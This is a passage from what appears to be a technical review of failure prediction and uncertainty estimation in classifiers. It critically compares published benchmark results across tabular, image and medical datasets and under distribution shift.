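Lahoti and colleagues divide the entropy into two parts. The first is the average entropy of the ten separate predictions, which they call aleatoric uncertainty and attribute to overlapping classes and noise. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among the ten models and indicates a lack of training data. They interpret P as a sign of the classifier's limitations. They intend the three amounts to guide the choice between withholding the prediction, collecting more data and using a better kind of classifier.

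For ranking failures, however, the division makes no difference. The two parts always add up to H(P), so the risk score depends only on P. Its slope is

1 + log₂((1 − P) / P)

which is positive until P reaches 2/3. Up to that point, ranking by the risk score is identical to ranking by P. Beyond it, the score falls as failure becomes more likely. A prediction with a 90% chance of being wrong gets a risk score of 1.37, while one with a 50% chance gets 1.50. Such high values of P should be rare for a reasonable classifier, so the AUROCs below mostly measure how well boosted trees can predict errors. They aren't evidence that separating the sources of uncertainty improves failure prediction.

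### Does Risk Advisor give consistent gains?

The experiments cover nine datasets: three sets of images, the ordinary versions of Census Income and Law School, and four shifted tables. The six families are logistic regression, random forests, SVMs, small neural networks and two kinds of convolutional network. Lahoti and colleagues tested the first four on every table and the convolutional networks on the images, which gives 27 combinations. A selection of the AUROCs, averaged over five runs, follows:

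| Data | Classifier | Own confidence | Trust score | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | Random forest | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Census Income | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Law School | Random forest | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Law School | Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| White-to-red wine | Neural network | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| White-to-red wine | Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
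| Heart Disease | Random forest | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50-layer convolutional network | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that Risk Advisor consistently outperforms the classifiers' own confidence, "barring a few exceptions", and that it outperforms the trust score on all datasets and families. The first claim is fair by count, since Risk Advisor has the higher AUROC in 23 of the 27 combinations, ties in three and loses only on Heart Disease with a random forest. The second claim has one exception, logistic regression on wine, but the difference is only 0.01 and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs, so this result is better called a draw.

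The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), also reported for all 27 combinations, shows the same pattern of wins and exceptions. This does not independently confirm the results, because PRR is the AUROC on a different scale.

The gain varies much more in size than in direction. Averaged over the six tabular settings, Risk Advisor improves on the classifier's own confidence by 0.11 for random forests, 0.06 for logistic regression, 0.05 for SVMs and 0.04 for neural networks. Most of the gain for neural networks comes from the wine dataset, and their gain on the other five datasets is between 0 and 0.04.

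The 24 tabular combinations also amount to fewer than 24 independent tests, because they come from four tables. The ordinary and shifted versions of Law School give nearly identical results for all four model families.

The large gains on forests should be read with caution because the forest baseline on Census Income may have been weak. The forest's own confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 on that dataset, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, the forest's MSP had a higher AUROC than that of logistic regression on all three tables, although comparisons between classifiers are only a rough guide. On Census Income, Lahoti and colleagues used an uncertainty score designed for forests instead of the plain MSP.

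A random forest with fully grown trees classifies nearly all of its training rows correctly, which leaves few errors for training the meta-learner. ConfidNet has the same problem with modern neural networks. The paper reports neither the depth of the forests nor their training accuracy, so it isn't clear how the meta-learner had enough errors to learn from.

The MSP baseline on CIFAR-10 is clearly weak. Its AUROC is 0.78 here, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel, Ding and colleagues, and Gogulapati all found about 0.92 to 0.94. Those results come from different networks that made different errors, so they don't prove that Risk Advisor, at 0.80, is worse than the MSP. But a gain of 0.02 over an unusually poor baseline is little reason to use Risk Advisor on images.

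The paper doesn't give the accuracy of the classifiers either. Readers therefore can't calculate AUGRC from these AUROCs or tell how many failures a user would be left with. They also can't check whether boosted trees would have been the better classifier, a doubt that also applies to NeighborAgg. Lahoti and colleagues have a partial answer, because they designed Risk Advisor for users who can't change the classifier.

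### What the trust score and calibration add here

In the same experiments, the trust score has a higher AUROC than the classifier's own confidence in only eight of the 24 tabular combinations. These are all four model families on wine, and forests and SVMs on both versions of Law School. On Census Income its AUROC is always lower, by up to 0.18 on the shifted version. Jiang and colleagues' claim that the trust score consistently beats the classifier's own confidence on tables with few features therefore doesn't hold on other tables.

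Neither they nor Lahoti and colleagues compared their estimators with calibrated confidence, on the grounds that calibration preserves the confidence ranking. Calibration can change that ranking, even with two classes. Suppose a classifier gives one patient a 10% probability of disease and another 85%. It is 90% confident that the first is healthy and 85% confident that the second is ill. If calibration changes the disease probabilities to 20% and 90%, their order stays the same, but the confidence scores become 80% and 90%, so the second prediction now ranks higher. With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the confidence ranking, but Platt scaling and other methods that can shift probabilities toward one class can change it.

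### Finding unfamiliar rows

Separating epistemic uncertainty from the other components matters for outlier detection, where Lahoti and colleagues use it alone. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar test rows from the four shifted tables and measured how well each score separated the two. For logistic regression trained on white wine, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.81. The classifier's own confidence had an AUROC of only 0.33, which means the classifier tended to be more confident about red wines than white ones.

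It beat the classifier's own score in 13 of 16 combinations. It lost twice to a random forest's own epistemic uncertainty and once to the MSP of a neural network on Heart Disease (0.54 against 0.63). The paper describes its AUROC as always above 0.5, but it was 0.48 for an SVM on Census Income. All four values on that dataset were close to 0.5, which suggests that the women's rows weren't very unusual relative to the men's rows used for training.

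Epistemic uncertainty can also guide the collection of new data. In another experiment, Lahoti and colleagues took the rows with the highest epistemic uncertainty from a reserve of labelled data, added them to the training set and retrained a logistic regression. On Heart Disease, its accuracy on unfamiliar patients rose from about 60% to 90% after they added 20% of the reserve. When they chose rows by the classifier's own confidence or the trust score, accuracy stayed at around 70%, even with 40% of the reserve. This result supports Risk Advisor more strongly than some of its failure-prediction results do, although it covers only one model family.

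### A benchmark that found no clear winner

Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*. They used seven two-class tabular datasets, including Census Income, credit-card defaults and heart disease. Their four main classifiers, all with default settings, were logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They also used CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that can estimate its own uncertainty, and an ensemble of ten neural networks.

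They kept each classifier fixed and compared its MSP with several alternatives. One was isotonic calibration, which fits a rising step function to the probabilities. Others came from conformal prediction, such as a p-value that compares a prediction with calibration examples from the predicted class. These are average error-detection AUROCs over the seven tables and ten random seeds:

| Classifier | MSP | Isotonic calibration | Conformal p-value |
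|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.797 | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.736 |
| Neural network | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.718 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.798 | 0.792 | 0.725 |
| CatBoost | 0.806 | 0.796 | 0.740 |

None of the alternatives beat the MSP on average. The conformal p-value was worse by 0.05 to 0.08. Isotonic calibration was slightly worse with every classifier, perhaps because its flat steps create ties. This suggests that calibrated baselines would have added little to the trust score and Risk Advisor papers, although calibration can in principle reorder predictions.

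Measures of total uncertainty for the ensemble and CatBoost only matched the MSP at finding errors. Disagreement within the model alone was clearly worse, with AUROCs of 0.748 for the ensemble and 0.676 for CatBoost. Disagreement was better than total uncertainty at finding outliers, as expected if errors occur mostly where classes overlap, but a simple distance to the ten nearest training rows did better than both measures.

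Bouvier and colleagues recommend the classifier's own probabilities as a simple and robust baseline for predicting errors. Their results do not necessarily contradict those of Lahoti and colleagues, because they tested neither the trust score nor a model trained on the classifier's errors. The calibrated and conformal scores only transform the classifier's existing probabilities, whereas the trust score, NeighborAgg and Risk Advisor use the features, which may contain information the classifier missed.

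Both sets of results are therefore believable. Reprocessing a classifier's probabilities seems to do little for failure prediction on two-class tables, while a second look at the features can help, particularly when the classifier is too simple for the data. How often it helps is uncertain, because Bouvier and colleagues report only averages over seven tables, and Lahoti and colleagues tested only four. (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* mixes images and tables, but concentrates on neural networks.)

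### Tabular foundation models

Comparisons since these studies also include tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL. These are transformers pretrained on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, they predict the labels of the remaining rows in a single pass, without further training.

*High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) compares four foundation models with boosted trees, neural networks and classical methods on 112 tables with at most 10,000 rows and ten classes each. It builds conformal prediction sets from each model's probabilities, aiming to include the true label 90% of the time. It then groups the sets by size, calculates how often each group includes the true label, and uses the lowest rate as the model's score. This score is meant to catch models that reach 90% overall by combining overconfident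 small sets with overcautious large ones.

Some of the averages, with the ordinary classification AUROC in the middle column, were:

| Model | Classification AUROC | Worst prediction-set coverage by size |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.890 | 0.494 |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 0.874 | 0.517 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.864 | 0.544 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.864 | 0.532 |
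| Neural network | 0.833 | 0.508 |
| Logistic regression | 0.823 | 0.578 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.815 | 0.637 |

De Melo Costa and colleagues conclude that foundation models classify better than boosted trees but give less trustworthy uncertainty estimates. In the last column, however, the two families differ by at most 0.05, which is less than the reported spread across tables of about 0.07 for each model. The gap was much larger on 20 synthetic tables with heavy noise and poorly separated classes, where foundation models averaged 0.61 and boosted trees 0.84.

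Neither column measures failure prediction, although the coverage score comes closer than the classification AUROC. When a prediction set contains a single label, that label is the model's prediction, so the share of single-label sets that miss the true label is a selective risk. But the coverage score is the minimum over all set sizes, and readers can't tell from the published averages which size produced it.

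The metric may also be biased against accurate models. Suppose a two-class model is right 95% of the time. To bring prediction-set coverage down to 90%, the conformal procedure has to leave out the true label for 10% of rows. The model is wrong on only 5%, so the procedure returns empty sets for at least 5% of rows. An empty set never includes the true label, so the worst coverage for that model would be zero. The published definition doesn't exclude empty sets. If the calculation included them, part of the apparent tradeoff between accuracy and reliability comes from the metric, which might help explain why nearest neighbours came last in one column and first in the other.

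In *TabReliBench*, a larger benchmark from October 2026, Zhao, Guo and colleagues also found that the ranking of foundation models depended on the reliability measure. The ranking also differed between their collection of tables and an existing one. Models were often poorly calibrated on difficult classification tables. The benchmark measures predictive accuracy, calibration and the quality of predicted distributions, so it too leaves open whether foundation models' confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions better than those of boosted trees.

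### Uncertainty in software-defect prediction

Software-defect predictors estimate which parts of a program contain bugs, so that developers know where to look first. Peng and colleagues' study is the broadest recent comparison of classical families, covering 16 classifiers and 36 tables from four public collections. The researchers picked the classifiers from 40 candidates by grouping those that made similar predictions. They calculated five measures of uncertainty, including MSP and entropy, but with two classes these give almost the same ranking.

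For each classifier and table, Peng and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over all predictions and correlated this average with performance. Average MSP correlated negatively with the false-positive rate (−0.48) and positively with classification AUROC (0.44), but had almost no relationship with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Average uncertainty correlated well with classification AUROC for neural networks and for ensembles designed for unbalanced classes, but not at all for a single decision tree.

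They then trained classifiers on one software project and tested them on another. Of 135 correlations across three collections, 22 changed direction, and 17 of those involved calibration. In the PROMISE collection, for example, higher average confidence went with better calibration within projects (a correlation of −0.21 with calibration error) but with worse calibration across projects (0.23).

These correlations also depend on how they are calculated. For the NASA tables, the within-project correlation between average MSP and classification AUROC is 0.49 when calculated for each classifier and then averaged, but −0.07 in another analysis that appears to pool all the classifiers.

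An average over a whole table can't show whether the uncertain predictions are the wrong ones. A classifier could give every prediction a confidence of 0.9 on an easy table and 0.6 on a hard one. Its average confidence would track its accuracy perfectly across the two tables, but its error-detection AUROC would be 0.5 on each. Another classifier could give its correct predictions reliably higher confidence than its wrong ones within every table, yet have an average confidence that doesn't correlate with accuracy across tables. Peng and colleagues had the probabilities and true labels needed to calculate error-detection AUROC for every classifier on every table, but did not include it among their measures.

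## Image datasets, from CIFAR to medical scans

In the simplest image benchmarks, the training and test images come from the same source, so none of the classifier's errors are caused by a new camera or hospital.

### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Three collections of photographs dominate this kind of test. The error rates below are typical of networks trained only on the dataset in question:

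| Dataset | Classes | Test images | Usual error rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10,000 | 5–7% | 500–700 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 20–30% | 2,000–3,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 15–30% | 7,500–15,000 |

Large networks pretrained on other images get more than 99% of CIFAR-10 right, which leaves fewer than 100 failures to rank.

The precision of a measured AUROC depends more on the number of failures than on the number of images. The AUROC is the share of correct predictions that rank above a failure, averaged over all failures. With many correct predictions, the chance error in this average shrinks with the square root of the number of failures, so it is more than twice as large with 100 failures as with 500, even if both test sets have 10,000 images. Two estimators on the same frozen network have the same failures, so part of the chance error cancels when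 we compare them.

The failures on CIFAR-10 are also concentrated among cats and dogs. The network that Gogulapati tested made 708 errors, including 67 dogs mistaken for cats and 66 cats mistaken for dogs. It recognized 97.1% of the cars but only 83.7% of the cats and 89.6% of the dogs. With 1,000 test images per class, cats and dogs account for about 38% of all failures. A good result on CIFAR-10 therefore depends heavily on giving low confidence to blurry images of cats and dogs. The network was also overconfident on the 1,000 images used to fit the combined scores, with an average MSP of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%.

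CIFAR-10 can't distinguish some estimators. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and softmax entropy ranked Gogulapati's test images almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. When a network splits nearly all the probability between two classes, both scores depend on the gap between those two probabilities. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have many more classes that can share the remaining probability, so the two scores can differ more.

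### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Most papers that propose a new estimator test it on a few of these datasets against a few other estimators. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues point out in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* that earlier evaluations used at most ten datasets and seven methods. They compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. Twelve of the image datasets are collections of tiny medical pictures. The others include CIFAR-10, MNIST and photographs of food, pets and cars, but not ImageNet or CIFAR-100.

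Some methods train the network to abstain. DeepGamblers, for example, adds an extra output for "no answer", and SelectiveNet trains a classifier and a selection score together for a chosen coverage. Others rank the predictions of an ordinary classifier, using the MSP, an ensemble of ten networks or a second model such as ConfidNet. Several hybrids train the network to abstain but then rank its predictions by the MSP.

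For each dataset, the researchers used 60% of the data for training, 10% for tuning, 10% for setting the acceptance threshold and 20% for testing. They set thresholds for seven target coverages between 70% and 99%. Their main metric is the relative error rate, which divides the selective risk by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. A value of 1 means that the classifier is no better than this guess. These are averages for the best and worst methods:

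| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% | More classes, 99% | More classes, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average MSP | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network, MSP | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| REG (second model predicts the loss) | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| DeepGamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | not among the worst two | not among the worst two |

The ensemble ranked first at every coverage, but its lead was rarely statistically significant. The top 8 to 14 methods, depending on the coverage and the type of task, did not differ significantly from each other. Nine of the 18 methods, including DeepGamblers, SelectiveNet and ConfidNet, were significantly worse than the leaders at least once, but the plain MSP never was.

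Methods that do not differ significantly may still differ slightly, because the test has to allow for 153 pairs among the 18 methods and can miss small differences. On tasks with more than two classes, the ensemble's relative error rate was about 8% lower than a single network's. The advantage was the same size at 99% coverage, where the system withholds almost nothing, as at 70%. This suggests the ensemble did better mainly by making fewer mistakes, since a better ranking should have widened the gap as coverage fell.

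The choice of score also matters for an ensemble. Another of the nine weaker methods used the same ensemble but ranked predictions by entropy instead of average MSP.

Pugnana and colleagues also applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for guaranteed risk with δ = 0.001, so a valid guarantee should fail only about once in a thousand attempts. Their strictest limit was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. At that limit, the ensemble with the average MSP accepted 48% of test cases on average, and its error rate averaged about a third of the limit. REG's error rate averaged almost three times the limit. Chance may explain part of this excess, because REG accepted few cases. But the bounds in Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper already looked too tight, and the same problem could affect these results.

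The study has two main limitations as a test of image classifiers. It averages results by number of classes, which mixes image datasets with tabular ones. It also uses a single split and a single network architecture for each dataset. Resampling the test set 100 times measures the variation due to the choice of test images, but not the variation due to training.

### ImageNet with a 50-layer network

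Hofman and colleagues supply the missing ImageNet comparison. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and fine-tuned it with 23 alternatives to an ordinary single network. They measured the accuracy of the accepted predictions and averaged it over all rejection rates. This is simply 1 minus AURC, so higher is better. Some of the results, averaged over three runs, are shown next to those for an 18-layer network that they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10:

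| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 0.934 | 0.988 |
| Credal ensemble | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Ordinary single network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.994 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.987 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.989 |

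A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Credal methods output a set of possible probability distributions, and a wide set means high uncertainty. Evidential methods, the last two in the table, train one network to output both class probabilities and the amount of evidence behind them.

On ImageNet, six of the 23 alternatives beat the single network, two tied with it and fifteen did worse. These six include ensembles and Bayesian networks, with and without credal sets. Hofman and colleagues conclude that how a method builds its ensemble matters more for this task than how it represents uncertainty. Both evidential methods did worse than the single network on both datasets.

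The largest gain was modest. The deep ensemble lowered AURC by 11%, from 0.073 to 0.065, and higher accuracy alone could explain this. If the single network was 80% accurate, its normalised AURC would be 0.29. A network with the same normalised AURC but 81.8% accuracy would match the ensemble's AURC of 0.065. Averaging several networks can easily raise accuracy by that much. As in the study of 44 datasets, the ensemble may therefore be a better classifier without being better at detecting its own errors.

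The ranking of methods also changed between the two datasets. The credal Bayesian network came second on ImageNet but did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. We can't attribute this to the images alone, because the architecture and training changed too. The variation between runs was at most 0.001 for the ImageNet methods in the table, but every run started from the same pretrained weights, so networks trained from scratch might vary more.

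The result for temperature scaling is odd. Temperature scaling can't change the predicted class, so a fall from 0.927 to 0.914 on the same network would have to come entirely from a worse ranking. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC of ImageNet classifiers. However, they ranked predictions by the MSP, while Hofman and colleagues used measures of total uncertainty, and a change of temperature can reorder predictions differently under those measures.

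### Why distances add so little

Gogulapati tried to improve on the MSP by adding a distance score, but this made the ranking worse on CIFAR-10. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* finds that distance scores designed for outlier detection also tend to do worse than the MSP at failure prediction, and it offers an explanation based on experiments with ImageNet. A network learns features that separate the classes, and its last layer turns this separation into class probabilities, so a distance that measures how well an image fits its predicted class mostly repeats information already in the MSP.

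The paper tests this by comparing two distances. One measures how far an image's features are from those of training images in the predicted class, and the other measures how far they are from those of training images in all classes. With a vision transformer, the class-specific distance alone had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than the other distance alone. When each distance was combined with the MSP, the difference shrank to about 0.2 points on every network tested.

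The paper proposes removing the 512 directions in which the features vary most, since these largely separate the classes, and measuring the distance in the remaining directions. The combined score then gives most weight to the MSP. This score helps most when the MSP ranks errors poorly and adds little when the MSP is already good, so the gains on ordinary ImageNet images are small and most of the benefit appears under distribution shift.

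### Six medical datasets with the classifier held fixed

Medical images are a harder test because classifiers make more errors on them and the errors cost more. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier identifies | Classes | Performance of a single network |
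|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | Organs in CT scans | 11 | 90% accuracy |
| PathMNIST | Tissue from the colon | 9 | 84% accuracy |
| BUSI | Breast tumours in ultrasound scans | 3 | 74% accuracy |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells | 8 | 66% accuracy |
| EyePACS | Diabetic eye disease that threatens sight | 2 | Classification AUROC of 0.90 |
| RSNA | Signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays | 2 | Classification AUROC of 0.87 |

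The three datasets with names ending in "MNIST" consist of images of only 28 × 28 pixels. The others have images of up to 512 × 512 pixels. (PathMNIST is not strictly a same-source test, because its training and test images come from different clinical centres.)

The scores were the softmax probability of the predicted class (MSP), Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of three networks, the trust score, ConfidNet and four others. DOCTOR, one of these four, sums the squared class probabilities. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, this sum rises and falls with the MSP, so the two scores rank predictions in the same order.

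Bernhardt and colleagues took unusual care to keep the classifiers comparable. For each dataset, they used the same architecture for every confidence score, and they trained every network with dropout, even though only Monte Carlo dropout also uses it at prediction time. Some earlier papers had trained the softmax baseline without dropout, so a rival method trained with dropout could look better only because dropout had improved the network. Bernhardt's team repeated the training with five random seeds. To compare the scores, they used AUROC and the share of failures accepted when the threshold keeps 80% of the correct predictions. They avoided risk-coverage curves because an ensemble can have a better curve simply by being more accurate.

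No advanced score consistently beat the softmax baseline on either metric. Ensembles were more accurate on every dataset, by about two points on the kidney cells, but they were not consistently better at detecting their own errors. The result held when Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the test with two other architectures, although they left out three scores that required a lot of extra training.

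The trust score did well on some datasets but much worse than the softmax baseline on the kidney cells and the chest X-rays. On both, the network's features separated the classes poorly. The trust score also did poorly on the table of credit-card defaults.

Scores had AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them a threshold that kept 80% of the correct predictions still let through a large share of the failures. Comparisons on the breast scans are also noisy because the test set has about 156 images, and an accuracy of 74% leaves only about 40 failures.

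*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* takes the same lesson from this literature.

That 2026 paper proposes scores based on how predictions change when an image is slightly altered. It treats the MSP and similar one-pass scores as the baselines any such method must beat.

### Why ConfidNet looked better at first

ConfidNet was designed to address a weakness of the MSP, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. If a network labels a dog "cat" with a probability of 0.9, the MSP is 0.9, but the probability of the true class is at most 0.1. ConfidNet trains a second network to predict the true-class probability, since a low value would expose the mistake. Its original paper reported better failure prediction than the MSP, but ConfidNet had no consistent advantage on the six medical datasets and was significantly worse than the leading methods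 at least once in the study of 44 datasets.

ConfidNet's training target explains much of the problem. When a prediction is correct, the true class is the predicted class, so the target equals the MSP. The target differs from the MSP only on the classifier's few training errors, so ConfidNet mostly learns to copy the MSP.

Holding back some training data would provide more errors to learn from, but would leave less data for training the classifier. REG and a similar method called SELE train the classifier on half of the data and use the other half to learn where it fails. In the comparison by Pugnana and colleagues, they were the two worst methods on tasks with more than two classes. Even at 99% coverage, their relative error rates were about 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the MSP of a network trained on all the data. At least part of their higher error must come from the weaker classifier.

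The number of datasets also affects how methods compare. The original ConfidNet paper used a few standard image datasets, including MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Pugnana and colleagues found that most of the claimed differences between methods disappeared once they added more datasets. Unequal use of dropout may also have made some new methods look better than they were, but Bernhardt and colleagues' examples are studies of Bayesian methods, so it is less clear that this applies to ConfidNet.

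The later comparisons may in turn be slightly unfair to ConfidNet. Bernhardt and colleagues followed the original code for its network and training settings, but they did not fine-tune the main classifier while training ConfidNet. They also chose the final version by its AUPR-Error on validation images, and the version that does best on that metric may not have the best AUROC.

### What clinical tasks demand of a metric

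Two studies from 2026 show why one average over all errors is not enough in medicine. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, trained a network on brain scans from 1,466 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The network predicts whether the tumour has a mutation in the IDH gene, whether it has lost two particular pieces of chromosome (1p/19q co-deletion), and its grade. The researchers tested it on 236 patients from two other collections and ranked the predictions by the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout:

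| | IDH mutation | 1p/19q co-deletion | Tumour grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 90% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 56% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| AUPR-Error | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Lift | 2.37 | 3.55 | 2.00 |
| AURC | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class. Lift is AUPR-Error divided by the error rate, so random scores have a lift of about 1. The three tasks rank in opposite orders by AUPR-Error and by lift. Lift is also biased, because it can't exceed 1 divided by the error rate. Its maximum is almost 10 for co-deletion but only about 3.4 for tumour grade.

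The network is close to useless for finding co-deletions, even though this task has the best accuracy, AUROC, lift and AURC. Only 25 of the 230 tumours with a known status have the co-deletion, so always answering "no" would be 89% accurate. The published figures imply that the network made 24 errors and found only about 3 of the 25 co-deleted tumours, so nearly all of its errors were missed co-deletions. Ranking errors below correct predictions is therefore almost the same task as separating co-deleted tumours from the rest, which would explain why the error-detection AUROC (0.84) nearly equals the classification AUROC (0.85). The scores contain useful information, but a doctor could use it more directly by lowering the threshold for a "yes".

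Mosquera Rojas and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five networks and a combination of the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout. No method was best on all tasks and metrics. The AUROCs for co-deletion were 0.84 for dropout, 0.84 for the ensemble and 0.81 for the combination, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals (0.76 to 0.91 for dropout). The comparison doesn't include the MSP of an ordinary single network, so it can't show whether any of these methods is worth the extra computation. The researchers also compared dropout rates on the test patients before choosing one, which may slightly favor Monte Carlo dropout.

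The same network also outlines the tumour on the scan. Combining its uncertainty about the outline with its uncertainty about the diagnosis didn't reliably help either. The AUROC stayed at 0.73 for IDH mutation, rose from 0.84 to 0.85 for co-deletion and fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for grade.

A system that withholds predictions can also withhold them disproportionately for rare conditions. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the smaller class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods reduced that class's share of the accepted cases to less than half its original share. With such a method, if 10% of patients had a disease, fewer than 5% of the accepted patients would have it. Sending the rejected patients to a doctor may be the right decision, but a low error rate on the accepted cases is then weak evidence that the system recognizes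 the disease well. Only two methods, both designed to preserve the classification AUROC, kept the class shares roughly unchanged.

Errors can also differ in cost. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, used 917 images of cervical cells, which a classifier has to label normal or abnormal. They compared a small vision transformer with an average of that network and a second one, using five-fold cross-validation:

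| | Single network | Average of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells labelled abnormal | 21 | 11 |

Averaging the two networks halved AURC and lowered it in all five folds, although calibration got worse and accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount. This is one of the clearer cases of ensembling improving how errors are ranked. But the single network may have been a weak baseline, because Albzour and Lam trained both networks with label smoothing, which Xia and colleagues found harms selective classification.

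The jump in error-free coverage from 18.3% to 72.8% is less reliable than the change in AURC because it depends on where one confident mistake falls in each ranking. Albzour and Lam also pooled predictions from five networks with different fitted temperatures, so the scores were not quite on the same scale. Pooling raised the single network's AURC from an average of 0.0045 to 0.0072 but barely changed the ensemble's, so it may explain part of the jump in coverage. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, about 668 accepted images without an error would show only that the ensemble's error rate on accepted images is below 0.45%, with 95% confidence.

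AURC also counts a missed abnormal cell and a false alarm as equally bad. In screening, a missed abnormality can leave a patient without treatment, while a false alarm leads to another check. If the system has to answer every case, the single network is better when a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the system can refer 30% of the images to a specialist, the ensemble is better on these data however the two errors are weighted, because it makes no errors on the images it accepts. Albzour and Lam call for a risk-coverage curve that uses clinical costs.

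The mix of patients also changes the result. About 74% of the cells in this dataset are abnormal, whereas most samples in a screening programme are normal. If only 5% of 1,000 cells were abnormal and the error rates within each class stayed the same, the single network would make about 83 errors and the ensemble about 44, nearly all of them false alarms. On the original data, they made about 34 and 27 errors per 1,000 cells. A clinical benchmark should therefore report errors separately for each class, so that a hospital can recalculate the risk for its own mix of patients and its own view of how serious each type of error is.

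## Failure prediction under distribution shift

A deployed classifier soon receives images from new cameras, new hospitals and later years. This distribution shift usually causes more failures, and it can also make confidence scores worse at ranking failures below correct predictions.

### Four kinds of shift

The classifier of apes and bears imagined by Jaeger and colleagues can run into trouble in several ways:

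- Corruption lowers the quality of an image without changing its content. A blurred or noisy photograph of an ape is an example.
- Sub-class shift brings in varieties or sources of a known class that the training data lacked, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape. Tissue images from a new hospital also belong here.
- New-class shift brings in images that fit none of the classes. A meerkat is a near (or semantic) case, because the image is still an animal photograph. A house number is a far (or non-semantic) case.
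- Change over time alters the data while the classifier is in use. A classifier of satellite images that learned from summer scenes may later see the same fields under snow.

Jaeger and colleagues count seasonal change as a sub-class shift, a term that also fits the shifted tabular datasets used to test Risk Advisor. Slow change also raises the question of whether a score that works in the first month still works in the thirtieth.

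### Why an outlier label is a poor substitute

Results on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, show how much outlier labels and failure labels can differ. Jaeger and colleagues trained a convolutional network that correctly classified 76.2% of test photographs from familiar cameras and 73.2% of those from new cameras.

A perfect outlier detector would reject every photograph from a new camera, including the majority that the network classifies correctly, and accept every photograph from a familiar camera, including the almost one quarter that the network misclassifies. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the detector would halve the coverage but lower the error rate only from 25.3% to 23.8%. If its output were used as a confidence score, the AUROC for detecting errors would be 0.52, barely better than chance.

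Unlike the outlier label, the failure label also depends on the classifier. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was wrong 27% of the time and a vision transformer 7%. There is also no exact level of blur at which a photograph becomes an outlier.

The two labels agree on new-class images, where every prediction is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues drop failures on ordinary images from their new-class tests to keep the focus on new-class images. The remaining predictions are correct ones on ordinary images and wrong ones on new-class images.

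This choice makes the AURC depend heavily on how many new-class images the test contains. In one test, a CIFAR-10 network's roughly 8,500 correct predictions are mixed with 26,032 images of house numbers, so only 24.6% of the predictions are correct. A perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.409, and the MSP has 0.429. Such values are useful for comparing scores within one test but not across tests.

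### The FD-Shifts benchmark

FD-Shifts, the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built, applies the same scores to ordinary and shifted images from six datasets:

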